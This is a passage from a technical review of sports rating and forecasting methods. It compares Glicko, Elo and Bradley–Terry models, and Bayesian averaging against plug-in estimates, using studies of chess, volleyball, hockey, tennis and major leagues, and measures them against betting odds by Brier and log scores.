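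The size of the gain is harder to judge because Dimitriev and Štrumbelj show it only in charts, whose scales run to about 0.004 for basketball and 0.03 for football. A forecaster who always gave the correct long-run rates of home wins, draws and away wins in the Premier League would score about 0.227 on the RPS, so a gain near 0.03 would be very large and would mostly reflect how badly the ordinary regression performed.

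The baseline is weak because nothing in it pulls a team's first few results towards the league average. The new method's prior is almost flat too, so the posterior is still centred on those early results, however lucky, and only the averaging and the refitted regression make the forecast more cautious. Shrinking each team's statistics alone might have achieved much of the same gain, as shrinking strengths does, but Dimitriev and Štrumbelj didn't test that.

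They tested a full Bayesian model of basketball that estimates the team statistics and the regression together, fitted by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It forecast worse than their approximation. They attribute this partly to the chains, which explored the posterior so slowly that 1,000 steps gave only about as much information as 200 independent draws.

Whelan and Wodon scored forecasts of 17 national college hockey tournaments, from 2003 to 2019, with 15 games each. For each tournament they fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the season so far and calculated its Bayes factor against a model that treats every game as a coin toss. A correct pick can at most double the Bayes factor, while a confident wrong pick can cancel many correct ones. In 2019 the plug-in forecasts, which use point estimates of team strength, finished with a Bayes factor slightly below 1, worse than coin tossing, because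 American International College upset St. Cloud State.

Over all 255 games, the Bradley–Terry forecasts clearly beat a simpler model based on each team's win-loss ratio, which ignores the strength of opponents. That simpler model beat coin tosses. But the plug-in forecasts and the forecasts averaged over a posterior performed too similarly for Whelan and Wodon to prefer either.

The 255 games were too few to reliably show a difference between the two kinds of forecast. If every game had been like Cornell against Quinnipiac, with a plug-in forecast of 81.7% and an averaged forecast of 80.0%, and 80.0% was exactly right, the averaged forecasts would gain, on average, 0.24 in total log score over the 255 games, a Bayes factor of about 1.3. Luck alone would typically move that total by about 0.70 in either direction, a factor of 2.

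The two methods also used different priors, a flat one for the plug-in forecasts and one worth two fictitious games per team for the averaged forecasts. Even a clear winner wouldn't have shown whether the averaging or the prior was responsible, so the result isn't evidence for or against averaging.

### How much accuracy is left to gain?

Betting odds show how far a forecast based only on past results is from the best available. *Predictability in Major League Sports* compares the two over 17 seasons in four American leagues. Its Bradley–Terry model uses plug-in strengths estimated from the current season's wins and losses. Its betting forecasts average the odds of several bookmakers and remove their profit margin. A third forecast gives every home team the league's home win rate so far that season. The Brier scores are for games in the second half of each season:

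| League | Games scored | Games per team in a full season | Home win rate only | Bradley–Terry | Betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB) | 19,301 | 162 | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.239 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 9,695 | 82 | 0.245 | 0.218 | 0.199 |
| American football (NFL) | 2,124 | 16 or 17 | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.203 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 9,478 | 82 | 0.248 | 0.245 | 0.236 |

The odds improve on the home win rate in every league. The Bradley–Terry model captures about 59% of that improvement in basketball, 40% in baseball and 25% in hockey, but only 9% in American football, where teams have the shortest records.

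The gap between the model and the odds mixes several shortcomings:

- **Home advantage.** The model leaves it out. NBA home teams won 57.1% of these games, and treating that as 50% costs about 0.005, a quarter of the gap. In the NFL the same omission costs about 0.003 out of 0.042.
- **Overconfidence.** As calculated earlier, giving each of the model's NFL picks a flat 60% would have scored 0.234. That closes about a quarter of the gap without any new information.
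- **Information.** The remaining NFL gap of about 0.03 comes largely from things the model never uses, such as earlier seasons, winning margins and injuries.

A posterior could fix the overconfidence, and a prior based on last season could supply some of the missing information. But a posterior calculated from the same wins and losses can't include information about injuries.

The model's probabilities added little in baseball and hockey either. Giving every pick the same probability, equal to the model's overall success rate, would have changed its score by at most 0.001. In basketball the probabilities helped, because a flat rate on the same picks would have worsened the score from 0.218 to 0.227.

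By this standard, Glicko's gains are modest. Its gain of 0.0068 in beach volleyball corresponds to about 0.003 in Brier score, and its gain of 0.0008 in chess to about 0.0004. The gaps between the forecasts and the odds in the table range from 0.006 to 0.042. Better-informed forecasts can close most of such a gap. In Choe and Ramdas's baseball comparison, for example, FiveThirtyEight's forecasts trailed the market by at most 0.0027.

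Forecasts can be more accurate than betting odds, but perhaps not by much. *Predictability in Major League Sports* reports that odds picked 69% of winners in both the NBA and the NFL, compared with 71% and 67% in a 1997 study of games from the 1980s and 1990s. Bookmakers' forecasts have barely improved, even though they now have far better data and computers.

*Tracking Football Team Strengths with a Bayesian Kalman Model* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a variance for each English league club and widens it between matches. With settings chosen from seasons up to 2015–16, the filter had a log loss of 1.036 on 20,096 later matches, where lower is better. Always giving one third to a win, a draw and a loss would score 1.099. The article reports no score for Elo or the betting odds on those matches, so we can't tell how much of the 0.063 improvement comes from tracking uncertainty and how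 much from simply knowing which teams are good.

### Betting profit as a test

Some researchers test forecasts by simulating bets against bookmakers' odds and measuring the profit. Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell (2025), in *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons*, estimated players' strengths and the shape of the win curve together from men's tennis results in 2021 and 2022. For each day of 2023 and 2024, they forecast the matches using results from the previous 12 months. They simulated a fixed-size bet with the bookmaker Pinnacle whenever the forecast implied an expected profit between 0 and 100%.

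Betting with the new model made a profit over the two years. The same strategy with the Bradley–Terry model did slightly better than betting at random, which loses the bookmaker's margin.

The test compares win curves more than it compares uncertainty with point estimates, because both models produce a posterior. The posteriors differ mainly in the shape they can take. A player's posterior has a single peak under the Bradley–Terry model but can have several with the estimated curve, which allows for the possibility that a player who beats stars and loses to outsiders is either strong and unlucky or weak and lucky. With the estimated curve, the posterior for Flavio Cobolli, an inconsistent player who rose into the top 40 in 2024, had more than one peak, although its mean was about the same under both models.

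Profit is also a noisy measure. The return on 2,000 equal bets at even odds has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, as large as a bookmaker's margin when that margin is low. Profit depends only on matches where the model disagrees with the bookmaker, and Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell remove the most extreme disagreements by excluding bets with very high expected profit. The rule is reasonable, since such disagreements often come from an injury the model doesn't know about, but a log score on every match would have been a stronger test of the probabilities.

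### The results side by side

The table lists each comparison with its main confound. Gains are in log score per game unless it states otherwise.

| Study | Games scored | Gain from allowing for uncertainty | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson | Chess, 2007 | Glicko over Elo: 0.0008 with one *K*, 0.0001 when *K* falls with experience | Glicko changes both updates and forecasts |
| Stephenson | The same games | Sticko over Elo: 0.0010 when *K* falls with experience | Sticko also uses opponents' ratings |
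| Glickman and colleagues | Beach volleyball, 2013–14 | Glicko over Elo: 0.0068 | Elo has one *K*; settings tuned on the scored matches |
| Tang and colleagues | Eight collections, 62,453 to 12.9 million games | Glicko over Elo: −0.0061 to +0.0068; TrueSkill over Elo: −0.0115 to +0.0122 | Uncertainty never widens; TrueSkill has a different win curve |
| Dimitriev and Štrumbelj | 12 NBA seasons; four seasons in each of five football leagues | Better Brier score and RPS, shown in charts | Match statistics instead of strengths; no shrinkage in the baseline |
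| Whelan and Wodon | 255 college hockey games | Too small to detect | The prior changes too |
| Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell | Men's tennis, 2023–24 | Higher betting profit | The win curve changes; both models have a posterior |
| *Predictability in Major League Sports* | 40,598 games in four leagues | No posterior forecast; odds lead by 0.006 to 0.042 in Brier score | The odds use far more information |

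Beach volleyball, with about 23 matches per pair, has one of the largest gains from tracking uncertainty, while the two datasets with thousands of games per competitor have gains of 0.0005 or less. The gain doesn't fall smoothly between them, because Glicko beats Elo in some datasets with 39 to 201 games per competitor and loses in others. In that range, differences in how the researchers set up the systems probably matter as much as the amount of data.

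The average number of games per competitor is also a poor guide to how much was known before each game. In the volleyball data, 72 pairs played at least 100 matches, while 243 played only one. The season charts from Dimitriev and Štrumbelj are better evidence because they follow the same teams as their records grow, and they clearly show the gain shrinking.

The average gain can also be small even when the gain for newcomers is large. By the earlier calculations, averaging over the uncertainty gains about 0.0137 for a 200-point favourite when both players have an RD of 200, and about 0.0002 when both have an RD of 50. If 5% of games were between players with an RD of 200 and the rest between players with an RD of 50, the average gain would be about 0.0009. That is close to Glicko's lead over single-*K* Elo in the 2007 chess games, but more than three quarters of the gain would come from the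 5% of games with the higher RD.
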